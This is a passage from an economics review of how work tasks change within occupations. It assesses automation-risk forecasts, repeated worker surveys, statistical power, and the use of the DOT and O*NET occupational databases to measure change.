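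The test also does not rule out errors that are related to pay. A confident worker might describe an ordinary job in grand terms and also negotiate a higher salary. Autor and Handel doubted that this was the main explanation but said they could not dismiss it. Nor would the test detect mistakes in the occupation code. If a coder enters a supervisor as a clerk, the data will show a clerk who manages people and earns more than the other clerks. The tasks and wage are accurate, but the data exaggerate how much clerks differ from one another.

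In the 2013 article, the routine scale, which matters most for the study of automation, had only a small and statistically insignificant relationship with wages within occupations. Workers in the same occupation could still do different amounts of routine work, since employers may pay them the same regardless. But the wage evidence for real differences between these workers is much stronger for cognitive and physical tasks than for routine ones.

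Some of the differences follow a pattern that noise alone would not produce. Among workers in the same occupation with similar education and experience, those interviewed in Spanish scored 0.61 standard deviations lower on abstract tasks.

### What happened to a forecast of automation

If workers in one occupation do different tasks, automation may threaten only some of their jobs. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) applied this idea to Frey and Osborne's forecast, which gave every worker in an occupation the same risk of automation.

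Arntz and colleagues began with the American workers in PIAAC and attached Frey and Osborne's scores to them by occupation. PIAAC's occupation codes were coarser than Frey and Osborne's, so each worker matched several possible scores. They entered each worker once for every possible score and fitted a statistical model that predicted the score from the worker's tasks, sex, education, income, firm size and other characteristics. They then gave more weight to the scores closest to the model's predictions, fitted the model again, and repeated this until the weights stopped changing. The final model produced a separate automation risk for each worker.

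Only 9% of American workers had an automation risk of at least 70%, the level Frey and Osborne had called high, compared with 47% in the original forecast. Arntz and colleagues also applied the American model to workers in another 20 countries, assuming that people with the same characteristics and tasks face the same risk everywhere. The average share of workers at high risk was again 9%, with results ranging from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Austria and Germany.

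The gap between 47% and 9% overstates the effect of the new method, because the data changed too. A later paper, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017), reports a like-for-like fall from 38% to 9% and attributes it to the variety of tasks within occupations.

Differences among workers in the same occupation should move some workers out of the high-risk group and others into it. If an occupation scores 80% but its workers range from 60% to 100%, some fall below the 70% threshold for high risk. With the same spread, some workers in an occupation that scores 60% rise above it. Frey and Osborne's scores clustered near the top and bottom of the range, so more workers would probably leave the high-risk group than join it. But for the share to fall from 38% to 9%, the typical worker in an occupation rated high-risk, and not just the unusual ones, has to fall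 below the threshold.

Arntz and colleagues' own examples support the same conclusion. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% risk of automation, but in the Princeton survey only 24% of these clerks had jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. They gave retail salespeople a 92% risk, but only 4% had jobs with neither. If 96% of salespeople deal with other people, their jobs hardly differ in this respect, so the example is better evidence that the score for the whole occupation was too high than that salespeople's jobs vary.

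Lorenz and Stephany argue that the choice of statistical model, rather than variation in tasks, explains most of the disagreement among forecasts. This is plausible partly because a regression's predictions vary less than the scores it is fitted to, unless the fit is perfect. Suppose half of all jobs have a risk of 90% and half a risk of 10%, and the survey answers account for a quarter of the variation. The predictions will cluster around 50%, and if they follow a bell curve, only about 16% of jobs will have a predicted risk of 70% or more, down from half, even if everyone in each occupation does identical work.

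A German estimate also suggests that researchers can arrive at a low figure without data on individual workers. Dengler and Matthes (2015), as reported by Lorenz and Stephany, calculated the routine share of each occupation's characteristic tasks and found that 15% of German workers had jobs at high risk. That is close to Arntz and colleagues' 12% for Germany, although Dengler and Matthes described whole occupations. It is therefore uncertain how much of the fall from 38% to 9% came from real differences among workers. One could find out by fitting the same model to each occupation's average tasks and seeing whether the share stayed near 9%.

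Osborne and Frey (2018) objected too. In *Automation and the future of work*, they complained that a model with sex, education and income among its predictors would rate a female taxi driver with a doctorate as safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven a taxi for decades. The criticism is fair, but removing those predictors does not bring the estimate back to 47%. A later OECD study, Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training*, used PIAAC with finer occupation codes. According to Osborne and Frey, it left out demographic variables and put 14% of jobs at high risk of automation, and another 32% at a risk between 50% and 70%.

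Osborne and Frey doubted that truck drivers' tasks varied enough to explain the difference between 14% and 47%, and asked the OECD to publish the spread of risk within each occupation. Frey told the New Statesman in 2020 that the OECD study did not include a single figure on it. They also argued that their model better reproduced the experts' verdicts on occupations it had not been shown, but that only tests agreement with the experts. *Behind the headline number*, a critique of the original forecast, finds major problems with the experts' subjective labeling of occupations as fully automatable. Arntz and colleagues and the OECD study both started from those labels, so neither can correct errors in them.

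All these forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. The experts judged the technology of about 2013, and Arntz and colleagues' model assigns lower risk to jobs that require more education or involve influencing other people. Much of that work is now exposed to generative AI, so the 9% figure is a poor guide to exposure in 2026. More recently, Wang and colleagues kept the useful part of the approach by scoring each job posting separately, although a posting describes the job on offer and not what the person hired will do.

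Osborne and Frey also argued that the differences among workers today may offer little protection from automation, because employers can simplify and standardize work so that a machine can do it. This argument does not depend on the technology of 2013. Farm laborers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on the soil and the weather, but in developed countries nearly all of them eventually adopted the tractor. The PIAAC data in these studies record each worker's tasks only once, so they cannot show whether employers are simplifying and standardizing work in this way.

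## Repeating a worker survey to see change over time

Osborne and Frey argued that employers can standardize varied work until a machine can do it. If employers are doing this, workers in the same occupation should report more standardized work in later surveys than in earlier ones. Checking this requires at least two rounds, or waves, of a survey. Interviewers have to ask the same questions and offer the same answer choices each time, and coders have to assign occupations by the same rules. Otherwise a difference between waves may come from changes in the survey rather than changes in the work.

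Most series draw a fresh sample for each wave, a design known as repeated cross-sections. Researchers average the answers within each occupation, compare the averages between waves, and put them into the shift-share formula. They can also see whether workers in an occupation have become more alike, but not which workers' tasks changed. If the average share of the week that bank tellers spend selling rises from 20% to 30%, existing tellers may be selling more, or banks may have replaced retiring tellers with new ones who sell more.

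A panel follows the same people from wave to wave, so it can separate those two cases, but it has other weaknesses. Some people drop out, and those who stay in an occupation for ten years may do different work from those who leave it. Unless the researchers keep adding new people, the panel also misses recent recruits, who may be doing the newest tasks. And if a coder records an unchanged job as "clerk" in one wave and "supervisor" in the next, the data will show a change of occupation that never happened. The main German, British and European surveys of work tasks are all repeated cross-sections.

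### West Germany from 1979

In 1979, two German institutes, one for vocational training and one for employment research, began surveying workers about their activities on the job. They repeated the survey in 1985/86, 1991/92 and 1998/99, with roughly 30,000 workers in each wave. Respondents marked the activities they did on a list. *Technical Change, Job Tasks, and Rising Educational Demands* (Spitz-Oener, 2006) sorted these activities into five groups and used the answers to study how work had changed within occupations.

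| Task group | Examples of activities |
|---|---|
| Non-routine analytical | Researching, planning, designing |
| Non-routine interactive | Negotiating, teaching, selling, managing staff |
| Routine cognitive | Calculating, bookkeeping, measuring |
| Routine manual | Operating machines, setting them up |
| Non-routine manual | Repairing, renovating, serving |

A worker's score for a group is the percentage of the group's listed activities that the worker does. Someone who does two of four analytical activities scores 50. Although economists often call these scores task shares, they aren't shares of working time, and a worker's five scores need not add up to 100. An engineer who draws up a plan once a month gets the same credit for planning as one who does it all day. If the second engineer hands most of the planning to a machine but still does a little, the score stays the same. The measure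 is therefore good at detecting when workers take up or drop an activity altogether, but poor at detecting changes in how much of it they do.

Spitz-Oener found that occupations required more complex skills than they had in 1979, as work moved toward analytical and interactive activities. She writes of skill requirements, but the survey recorded what people did, so this is evidence about tasks. The changes were largest in the occupations that took up computers fastest. This is more informative than finding that computer users do more analysis, because she compared each occupation with itself at an earlier date. Permanent differences between occupations, such as accountants doing more analysis than bricklayers, therefore can't produce her result. Something else that changed at the same time could still produce it. For example, a firm whose customers start to want advice might retrain its clerks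 as advisers and buy them computers.

She also estimated that changes in the content of occupations accounted for about 36% of the recent rise in the education level of the workforce. An earlier working paper put it at about 50%. The published figure is the better one to cite, but neither is a direct measurement, because a researcher has to convert changes in tasks into changes in education. Suppose, as an invented example, that occupations scoring 10 points higher on analytical tasks have a graduate share 5 percentage points higher. If the average score then rises by 8 points, the predicted rise in the graduate share is 4 percentage points. If the actual rise is 11 percentage points, task change "accounts for" 36% of it. If the difference in graduate share were 7 percentage points instead of 5, the same survey answers would give 51%. The estimate can therefore change easily with the conversion,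 though this may not be why it fell between the two versions.

The calculation also doesn't show which change caused the other. Employers may have hired graduates because the work had become more analytical, or universities may have produced more graduates and employers then found more analytical work for them. Other researchers have used the German surveys to study how task change affected wages.

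### More routine work in fewer routine jobs

Eurofound, the EU agency that researches working conditions, has run the European Working Conditions Survey since 1990. Bisello and colleagues used it to compare 1995 with 2015 in the 15 countries that belonged to the EU before 2004. They looked at eight attributes of work, and Freeman and colleagues report that changes within occupations outweighed shifts in employment for seven of them. The exception was the use of physical strength, which did not change within occupations.

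For social tasks, such as dealing with customers, the two parts had opposite signs. Jobs with a lot of social tasks grew faster than other jobs, but workers in both groups reported doing these tasks less than before.

Routine work showed the reverse pattern, as routine jobs shrank but workers reported more routine. *Routinization of work processes, de-routinization of job structures* (Fernández-Macías, Bisello and colleagues, 2023) combined the working conditions survey with the EU's labor force survey in a shift-share analysis. It measured both repetitiveness, which combines questions about repetitive hand or arm movements, short repetitive tasks and monotony, and standardization, which covers whether workers have to meet numerical targets and precise quality standards. The figures below come from a later summary in *Work in the Digital Era* (Fernández-Macías, González Vázquez and colleagues,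 2025) and are given on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Workers' reports, 1995 | Workers' reports, 2015 | Reported change | Due to employment shifts | Remainder, within jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitiveness | 41.0 | 43.3 | +2.3 | −1.6 | +3.9 |
| Standardization | 54.0 | 58.6 | +4.7 | −1.0 | +5.7 |
| Computer use | 27.0 | 44.4 | +17.4 | +2.4 | +14.9 |

(Some rows are 0.1 out because of rounding. A "job" here means an occupation within a particular industry, which is a finer unit than the occupation alone.)

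An invented example with similar numbers shows how repetitive work can grow while repetitive jobs shrink. Suppose machine operators score 70 for repetitiveness and make up 30% of workers, while everyone else scores 30. The average is 42. Operators then fall to 25% of workers, which on its own would lower the average to 40. But the operators' score rises to 72 and everyone else's to 34, which brings the average to 43.5. Most of the increase comes from people whose work was not very repetitive to begin with, because there are so many of them.

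The European increases were also concentrated in occupations that people seldom think of as routine. Eurofound's *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work* lists managers, professionals and clerical workers among the groups reporting the largest rises. Fernández-Macías and colleagues suggest that computers explain both the fall in routine jobs and the rise in routine work within jobs. Software took over much of the calculating and record-keeping that clerks used to do, so firms needed fewer clerks. The same software handles information most easily in a standard form, so professionals now fill in preset forms, follow coded workflows and report against numerical benchmarks. This explanation is plausible and fits the large rise in computer use within jobs. But Eurofound also mentions subcontracting and international supply chains, which require common standards with or without computers. In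 Spanish case studies of two newer technologies, 3D printing and networked sensors, workers gained autonomy.

The within-job figures are less reliable than the reported ones, because the researchers calculated them indirectly. They started with the change that workers reported and subtracted the change that employment shifts would have caused if each job had kept a fixed score. The fixed scores come from a database that draws on several sources, and they don't match the survey exactly. For 1995 they imply an average repetitiveness of 46.3, while workers reported 41.0. A constant gap between the two sources would cancel out, but any change in the gap would end up in the within-job figure, as would the interaction between the two kinds of change. An earlier version of the calculation gave a reported rise in standardization of 5.8 points instead of 4.7. The exact sizes are therefore uncertain,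 but the direction seems fairly safe, since the reported averages rose even though employment was moving away from routine jobs.

These results bear on Osborne and Frey's argument. Eurofound points out that managers in earlier periods also standardized work before machines took it over, first in factories and then in offices, and that a new round of standardization could prepare more work for automation. The survey shows work becoming more standardized in occupations that forecasters had considered safe, but it doesn't show that a programmer could now write rules for that work. For example, a teacher whose school sets exam targets would score higher on standardization, though teaching a class is no easier to codify than before.

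### What the later waves add

Interviewers for the 2024 wave spoke to 36,644 people in 35 countries, according to Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*. Workers' use of their skills and access to training had improved since 2010, but Eurofound's *Trends in job quality* also records declines in how far workers could influence work processes, help improve them, and apply their own ideas. Most physical demands fell over the same period.

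If employers were still standardizing work, one would expect workers to lose influence over how they do it. But Eurofound's figures are for the whole workforce and don't separate change within occupations from shifts in employment between them. The American data that Freeman and colleagues assembled do separate the two, for a similar question. The share of workers reporting a high degree of freedom to make decisions fell from 71.5% in 2005 to 66.8% in 2015. Nearly all of the fall, 4.5 percentage points, occurred within occupations, while employment shifted slightly toward occupations with more freedom.

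In 2024, interviewers also asked workers how technology had changed their tasks. Over 40% said it had added tasks and 30% said it had removed some, according to Eurofound's *Four decades of data reveal a European workforce transformed beyond recognition*. These answers depend on workers' memories and on what they believe caused the change, so they can't replace a comparison of two survey waves.

The British Skills and Employment Survey goes back to 1986. Since 1997, interviewers have asked respondents how important each of a long list of activities is to their job, from "essential" to "not at all important". These ratings capture changes of degree that the German checklist misses. British employees, too, reported losing influence over how they did their tasks, particularly during the 1990s.

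The German survey continued after 1999, with waves in 2006, 2012 and later. But the number and content of the task questions vary between waves, so researchers can't simply extend Spitz-Oener's series to the present. They can follow only the activities that every questionnaire covers in comparable words, and these are least likely to include newer kinds of work.

### How many workers a comparison needs

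Two samples of workers will differ a little by chance even if their work is the same. The number of people needed to tell a real change from chance depends on the size of the change. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a change that is real (the power). With a fresh sample in each wave, the number of workers needed per wave is

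n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the change in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. For a change of 0.2 standard deviations, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.04, or 392 workers in that occupation in each wave. A change of 0.2 is not trivial. It is about what would happen if the share of tellers who sell financial products rose from 50% to 60%.

With 30 workers per wave, the smallest change researchers could detect with the same reliability is 2.8 × √(2/30), or 0.72 standard deviations. The share of tellers who sell products would have to rise from 50% to about 83% for researchers to detect the change.

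Few surveys come near 392 workers in one occupation. Even in the large German waves, 30,000 workers spread evenly over 176 occupations would give about 170 in each, enough to detect a change of 0.30. The European survey averages about 1,050 interviews per country, or about 24 for each of the 43 occupational groups at the second level of the international classification. In 2017 the British survey had about 3,300 respondents, or nine for each occupation in the most detailed national classification. These are averages, and large occupations have more respondents. If interviewers visit several households in the same neighborhood, a survey needs somewhat more workers than the formula gives, because neighbors tend to resemble one another.

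Pooling occupations solves the problem for the workforce as a whole. Suppose a survey covers 100 equally large occupations, with 30 workers from each in every wave. The standard error of the change in a single occupation (the typical size of the chance error) is √(2/30), or 0.26 standard deviations. When researchers average the changes in all 100 occupations, most of the errors cancel because some estimates are too high and others too low. The standard error of the average is a tenth as large, 0.026, so they can detect an average within-occupation change as small as 0.07 standard deviations. A survey with only a few tellers can therefore still support a claim that work has changed within occupations on average.

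The pooled result does not show which occupations changed. If none of the 100 had changed, about five would still show a statistically significant change by chance. If every one had changed by 0.2, only about 12 would show a significant change. Those 12 estimates would each be at least two and a half times the true change, because with 30 workers per wave an estimate has to reach 0.51 to be significant. A list of the "most transformed occupations" from such a survey would consist largely of the occupations with the most chance error. Researchers can combine similar occupations to get larger samples, but they then cannot see differences within each group.

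A panel needs fewer people, because comparing each worker's answers across waves removes the lasting differences between workers. If answers in the two waves have a correlation of 0.6, the required sample falls by 60%, from 392 people to 157. Those 157 must stay in the occupation and answer both times.

### How a series breaks

Larger samples and pooling reduce chance error, but they don't reduce an error that affects every occupation in the same direction. For example, if a new wording raises everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations, that increase is almost four times the standard error of the average in the survey of 100 occupations. Researchers would report a highly significant change even though the work had stayed the same.

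Changing the list of activities can change a worker's score even if her work and the wording of each item stay the same. A worker who does two of four analytical activities scores 50. If the next questionnaire drops one of the two she does, she does one of three and scores 33. Researchers can avoid this by using only the items that appear in every wave, but this makes the measure narrower.

Researchers sometimes have to compare survey waves whose questions changed completely. Germany's microcensus, an official survey of 1% of the population, recorded workers' main activity 16 times between 1973 and 2011, but its designers replaced the list of possible answers in 1982 and doubled its length in 1996. One way to connect the data across the 1996 change is to assume that the tasks in each occupation stayed the same between 1995 and 1996, and to treat any jump between those years as an effect of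 the new list. That assumption is reasonable over one year, but it erases any real change in that year, and a mistake in matching old answers to new ones will carry over into every later wave. The microcensus can also miss gradual change because it records only the main activity. A clerk who cuts filing from 80% of the week to 55% will name filing both times.

Changing how people answer a survey can also change their answers. Someone may admit to monotonous work on a web form but not to an interviewer, and an interviewer can explain an unclear question while a web form usually can't. Eurofound is preparing to move the European survey from face-to-face interviews to an online questionnaire. *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, from the German social science institute GESIS, describes the institute's tests of the online version in German and Polish, which checked whether people understood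 the adapted questions in the same way as the originals. Eurofound also ran an experimental online survey alongside the 2024 interviews to find out how it could preserve the trends, according to its *Europäische Erhebungen über die Arbeitsbedingungen (EWCS)*. Running both versions in the same year is the best available way to measure the effect of the switch, since the work itself can't have changed between them. If online respondents score 0.1 lower on some item, researchers can allow for that in later waves, but they first have to make sure that the people who agreed to answer online do similar work to those who agreed to an interview.

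Revised occupation codes cause a different kind of break. When the international classification changed in 2008, many shopkeepers moved from the managers' group into sales. The average tasks recorded for managers then changed because different people were counted as managers. If coders give each respondent in one wave both the old and the new code, researchers can measure how much the revision shifts the results. Otherwise they have to merge categories until the old and new versions match, which is how the microcensus series ended up with 176 occupational groups. As with the two kinds of clerk discussed earlier, movement between merged occupations then looks like change within one.

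Even when a survey repeats the same questions and occupation codes, an occupation's average score can change because the mix of workers in it changes. Eurofound reports that women, older workers and migrants make up a growing share of Europe's workforce. In the United States, Autor and Handel found that workers interviewed in Spanish scored 0.61 standard deviations lower on abstract tasks. With that gap, a rise of 10 percentage points in these workers' share of an occupation would lower its average score by about 0.06 standard deviations, even if no individual's work changed.

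That fall is an error if the newcomers do the same tasks as other workers but understand the questions differently. If they do different tasks, the occupation's task content has changed, even if employers have not redesigned anyone's job. Researchers often reweight the later wave to match the earlier one in age, education and other traits. This removes changes caused by a different mix of workers, but it can also remove real changes in tasks. For example, a bank that turns its tellers into financial advisers may start hiring graduates to do the new work. Holding education constant would then remove part of the change that the survey was meant to find.

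## Using occupational databases to track change

General surveys of workers reach few people in rare occupations. The US Department of Labor instead gathers information one occupation at a time. It did this for the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (DOT), last published in 1991, and still does so for O\*NET, which replaced the DOT in 1998. Each database scores nearly every occupation in the country on the same list of characteristics, so a researcher can in principle compare the scores for dietitians or team assemblers with earlier scores for the same occupation. But the scores in any one release come from many different years, and sometimes from different kinds of rater.

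### Who supplies the ratings

The first Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT) appeared in 1939 as a guide for public employment offices. For later editions, government examiners watched people at their workplaces and scored more than 12,000 narrowly defined occupations on 44 characteristics, including training time, physical demands and the aptitudes a worker needed. Unlike workers rating their own jobs, an examiner can apply one standard to every occupation. But the Labor Department revisited few occupations after 1977 and reissued most of the old entries. SkillTRAN, a vocational software company, sorted 12,761 DOT entries by the year of their last update. About 81% dated from 1977, and only 12% from 1986 or later.

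O\*NET's scores also came from experts at first. Occupational analysts supplied every score in release 4.0, published in 2002. They used the DOT as a reference, according to *Routinization, within-occupation task changes and long-run employment dynamics* (Consoli, Marin and colleagues, 2023). Since 2003, O\*NET has gradually replaced the analysts' scores with answers from people who do the work.

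O\*NET's contractor finds workers to survey by sampling workplaces from a list of about 18 million and then sampling employees within them. O\*NET's sampling plan for 2024 to 2027 sets a target of 20 completed copies of each of three questionnaires per occupation, but the contractor may stop looking once it is sure of 15. In the years that Freeman and colleagues studied, the usual number was 20 to 40 workers. By the formula in the previous section, 20 workers at each of two dates are enough to detect a change of about 0.89 standard deviations in a single occupation.

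O\*NET uses "occupation experts" for occupations whose workers are hard to find. These experts must have five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor. O\*NET has relied on them more as fewer employers and employees respond. Analysts still rate skills and abilities. An occupation's score can therefore change because a supervisor answered instead of a worker, or a worker instead of an analyst.

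### Why two annual releases are not two measurements

Each release of O\*NET contains scores for about 900 occupations, but O\*NET carries most of the scores over from earlier releases. O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* lists new ratings of work activities for 100 occupations in each of releases 23.0, 24.0, 25.0 and 26.0, and for 80 in release 27.0. Release 31.0, in August 2026, added more, with new ratings for 177 occupations.

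O\*NET's summary of updates can mislead researchers because it counts any edit, such as a new job title or a software package that analysts found in job advertisements. It lists all 923 occupations as updated in 2025, but release 30.0, which contained that year's new answers from workers and experts, included new ratings for only 78.

Carrying over old scores distorts the trend in a database's averages. Suppose O\*NET re-rates a different tenth of all occupations at the end of every year. After a long period without change, work in every occupation starts to shift by one point a year at the beginning of 2023. By the end of 2024, the true change is two points. In the database, the occupations re-rated in 2023 have moved by one point, those re-rated in 2024 by two, and the other 80% not at all, so the average has moved by only 0.3 points. If the shift continues for more than ten years, the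 database average will eventually rise by one point a year, but it will still lag several years behind the actual work. Each year, a tenth of occupations will appear to change by ten points and the rest will show no change.

This delay matters a good deal for studies of generative AI. Since the 27.0 release of 2022, O\*NET has published new ratings of work activities for at most 425 occupations, fewer than half of the total. For the others, the latest release still describes work as it was before ChatGPT. Most occupations therefore have the same ratings in the 2022 and 2026 releases, so a researcher who finds little change between them cannot conclude that the work itself changed little.

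### Building a usable panel

Freeman and colleagues built a panel of occupations that avoids most of this problem. Their procedure, with some precautions added for later releases, has six steps.

1. Keep the items that workers rate. Freeman and colleagues used four questionnaires, on work context, work activities, knowledge, and education and training, and left out the skills and abilities that analysts score. Items about the "level" of an activity need extra care, because O\*NET has since rewritten the examples that tell respondents what each point on the scale means.
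2. Date every score by when O\*NET collected it, which may be years before the release that contains it. The database has listed the date and source of its scores since release 5.0.
3. Drop carried-over scores. For the starting point, Freeman and colleagues accepted only answers from 2003 to 2008, and for the end point only answers from 2013 to 2018.
4. Move the scores to common years. If an occupation scored 3.0 in 2004 and 3.6 in 2016, it rose by 0.05 a year, which gives 3.05 for 2005 and 3.55 for 2015.
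5. Match the occupation codes. O\*NET revised its classification in 2006, 2009, 2010 and 2019. After the last revision, it filled in 53 occupations with scores from their predecessors and labeled them "Analyst - Transition". These are not new measurements either.
6. Weight each occupation by its employment in the year concerned, so that the averages describe workers and not job titles.

The fourth step assumes that work changed at a steady rate, and it is riskier when both ratings fall inside the target years. If an occupation was rated in 2007 and 2013, the researcher has to increase the observed six-year difference by two-thirds to estimate a ten-year change, which increases any chance error by the same proportion.

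The third step discards a lot of data. O\*NET covered about 87% of American employment in 2005, but the 371 occupations left in the panel after all the steps covered only 57.7% that year and 60.4% in 2015. Ross (2015), in *Skill Biased Technical Change*, had earlier built a panel from 19 releases by interpolating linearly between consecutive releases. This method uses every release, but it records no change when a score is carried over from one release to the next, and it can assign several years of real change to the months between two releases.

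### What changed between 2005 and 2015

With this panel, Freeman and colleagues split the change in each job characteristic into within, between and interaction parts, using first-year weights. Three of their results, in percentage points:

| Share of workers who report | 2005 | 2015 | Change | Within | Between | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A highly or completely automated job | 17.4% | 14.3% | −3.1 | −2.9 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
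| Repetitive motions for more than half their time | 47.9% | 48.7% | +0.8 | +1.3 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| That work with a group or team matters a great deal | 74.2% | 79.8% | +5.6 | +5.3 | +0.7 | −0.4 |

(The parts do not always add up exactly, because of rounding.)

Changes within occupations contributed more than shifts in employment between occupations for all 17 characteristics in the study's main table. For eight of the 17, including repetitive motions, using fixed 2005 occupational descriptions would have reversed the measured direction of change.

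Freeman and colleagues repeated the calculation for all 244 questions in the four questionnaires, and the within part was larger for 222 of them. These results are weaker evidence than 244 independent ones would be, because workers rated 74 of the items twice, once for importance and once for level. Sampling error also tends to make the within part larger. An unrepresentative sample of workers in 2015 changes an occupation's score, which affects the within part but not the between part, since the between part uses only the 2005 scores and the employment figures. Still, sampling error is unlikely to produce a majority of 222 to 22.

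Chance could account for some of the small changes. If each occupation had 30 respondents at each date and all occupations were the same size, chance alone would typically move the average share by up to 0.7 percentage points, and by more when a few large occupations dominate. The within-occupation part of the change for repetitive motions, 1.3 points, is not far outside that range, while the 5.3 points for teamwork are well outside it.

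Most of the changes were modest. Teamwork rose the most of the nine comparable shares in the table, by about half a percentage point a year. Public speaking rose from 14.3% to 18.7%. Freeman and colleagues conclude that if later change follows the same pattern, workers and firms will probably have time to adjust. Their data end in 2018, so they can't show whether changes from generative AI have followed that pattern.

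The fall in reported automation is the most surprising result, because firms had bought a great deal of software and machinery over the decade. Freeman and colleagues observe that it runs counter to fears of growing automation but is consistent with automated occupations losing employment. Such losses can explain little of the fall, because only 0.6 of the 3.1 points came from shifts between occupations. Workers may stop thinking of a task as part of their job once a machine does all of it, and describe only the tasks that remain. The question, "how automated is your current job?", also sets no standard, so people may judge by what they are used to, and a system that impressed them in 2005 may have seemed ordinary by 2015.

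The between-occupation parts are small largely because occupations' starting characteristics barely predicted their later employment growth. Freeman and colleagues report in their online appendix that the initial degree of automation explains 0.8% of the variation in growth among the 371 occupations, and initial repetitiveness explains 0.3%. Automated occupations shrank slightly on average, but many grew, and many occupations with little automation shrank.

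Of the possible causes of change within occupations, Freeman and colleagues give figures only for software. They cite unpublished work by Hu and Freeman in which the number of software categories per occupation rose from 12.5 in 2015 to 15.8 in 2018, with 90% of the increase occurring within occupations. Those years come after the period that Freeman and colleagues decomposed, and a longer list of software doesn't show which tasks the software changed.

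### The 1977 and 1991 editions of the DOT

For earlier decades, researchers have to use the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT). In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) matched occupations between the 1977 and 1991 editions to measure how much tasks had changed within occupations that kept the same name. They then converted the changes in tasks into demand for college graduates. Their model explains 60% of the estimated shift in demand toward college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998, and changes within occupations of the same name account for almost half of that 60%. In a 2001 working paper, Autor and colleagues had attributed 30 to 40% of the shift to changes in tasks, and more than half of the effect of computers to changes within occupations.

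These are shares of an effect on education, so they can't be compared with the within-occupation shares in O\*NET. Like Spitz-Oener's German estimate, they depend on how the researcher translates tasks into schooling.

If examiners did not revisit an occupation between the two editions of the DOT, comparing the editions shows no change in it, even if the work changed. Four-fifths of the entries still date from 1977, so the DOT probably understates change within occupations. The error is smaller if examiners chose to revisit the occupations that had changed most.

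### Joining the DOT to O\*NET

Consoli and colleagues built a longer series by linking the DOT and O\*NET. They used the 1977 and 1991 DOT for 1980 and 1990, and O\*NET releases from 2002 and 2012 for 2000 and 2010. They combined the detailed job titles into 322 occupations with census employment figures. Because O\*NET has about 400 scales and the DOT only 44, they had to find pairs of items with similar names, descriptions and scales, and they chose four pairs.

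| Kind of task | DOT item | O\*NET item |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Clerical perception | Clerical knowledge |
| Routine manual | Manual dexterity | Average of manual dexterity and arm-hand steadiness |
| Non-routine analytical | Mathematical development | Average of mathematics knowledge and mathematics skill |
| Non-routine interactive | Language development | Speaking |

From these they calculated an index of routine task intensity for each occupation and year:

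RTI = log [(clerical + manual) / (mathematics + language)]

An occupation that scores 4 for clerical, 3 for manual, 2 for mathematics and 3 for language has an index of log(7/5), or 0.34. If its clerical score falls to 3, the index drops to log(6/5), or 0.18. If the clerical score stays at 4 and mathematics rises to 3 instead, the index drops to log(7/6), or 0.15. The index measures routine work relative to other work, so it can fall even when nobody does less routine work. Consoli and colleagues prefer a ratio partly because it can smooth out changes of scale between the two databases.

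They split the change in the index three ways, separating shifts among occupations inside an industry from shifts among industries.

| Change in the index | 1980–1990 | 1990–2000 | 2000–2010 | 1980–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within occupations | +0.022 | −0.072 | −0.011 | −0.062 |
| Between occupations | −0.032 | −0.025 | −0.011 | −0.067 |
| Between industries | −0.018 | −0.010 | −0.009 | −0.037 |
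| Total | −0.028 | −0.107 | −0.031 | −0.166 |

Change within occupations accounts for 37% of the fall over the 30 years and 67% of the fall in the 1990s. In the 1980s, change within occupations was in the opposite direction.

The 1990 scores come from the DOT and the 2000 scores from O\*NET, so any difference between the databases looks like a change in work during the 1990s. The 37% depends entirely on this comparison. Without the 1990s, the within part is slightly positive, at +0.011.

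Some of the paired items also measure rather different things. Clerical perception in the DOT is the ability to notice details, proofread words and numbers, and avoid arithmetic errors. Clerical knowledge in O\*NET covers word processing, filing systems and office procedures, so a proofreader could score high on the first and low on the second. For mathematics and language, the DOT scale runs from 1 to 6 and the O\*NET scale from 0 to 7, and Consoli and colleagues cut off the ends of the O\*NET scale to match the DOT's.

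Consoli and colleagues tested the join between the 1991 DOT and the first O\*NET scores in several ways. Average scores for mathematics, language, manual work and the index as a whole did not differ significantly between the two, though those for clerical work did. Computer use was related to the four items in much the same way in every decade. Their main results also held when they replaced the 2002 release, which relied on analysts, with a 2006 release that relied mostly on workers. These checks are encouraging, but the first also counts against a large real change in the 1990s, which should have shifted the averages too. The decomposition may show such a change because it gives more weight to large occupations. Consoli and colleagues warn that the join may have biased their results.

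The series seems weakest for professional, managerial and technical occupations, where the index fell within occupations by 0.175 in the 1990s and rose by 0.140 in the 2000s. Consoli and colleagues suggest either that machines had become better at work such as drafting reports or that their measure is limited for these occupations. The second explanation seems more likely, because one odd set of scores would produce an abrupt fall and recovery around the 2002 release. Among clerical occupations, the index fell within occupations by 0.050 in the 1990s and by 0.075 in the 2000s, when both sets of scores came from O\*NET. That decline is more credible, although the raters changed from analysts to workers between the two sets.

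Spitz-Oener's German survey and the American newspaper advertisements that Atalay and colleagues studied also show faster change within occupations in the 1990s than in the 1980s, and neither source relies on the join between the DOT and O\*NET. It is therefore reasonable to believe that routine work declined faster within occupations in the 1990s, but the 67% figure deserves much less confidence.

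Cavounidis, Dicandia and colleagues, in *The Nature of Technological Change 1960-2016*, offer a single explanation for changes both between and within jobs. They estimate from workers' movements between jobs that productivity grew quickly in routine cognitive work and work that needs finger dexterity, and slowly in abstract and social work. These estimates come from an economic model, so they are a different sort of evidence from a direct comparison of job descriptions.

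### When the list of tasks changes

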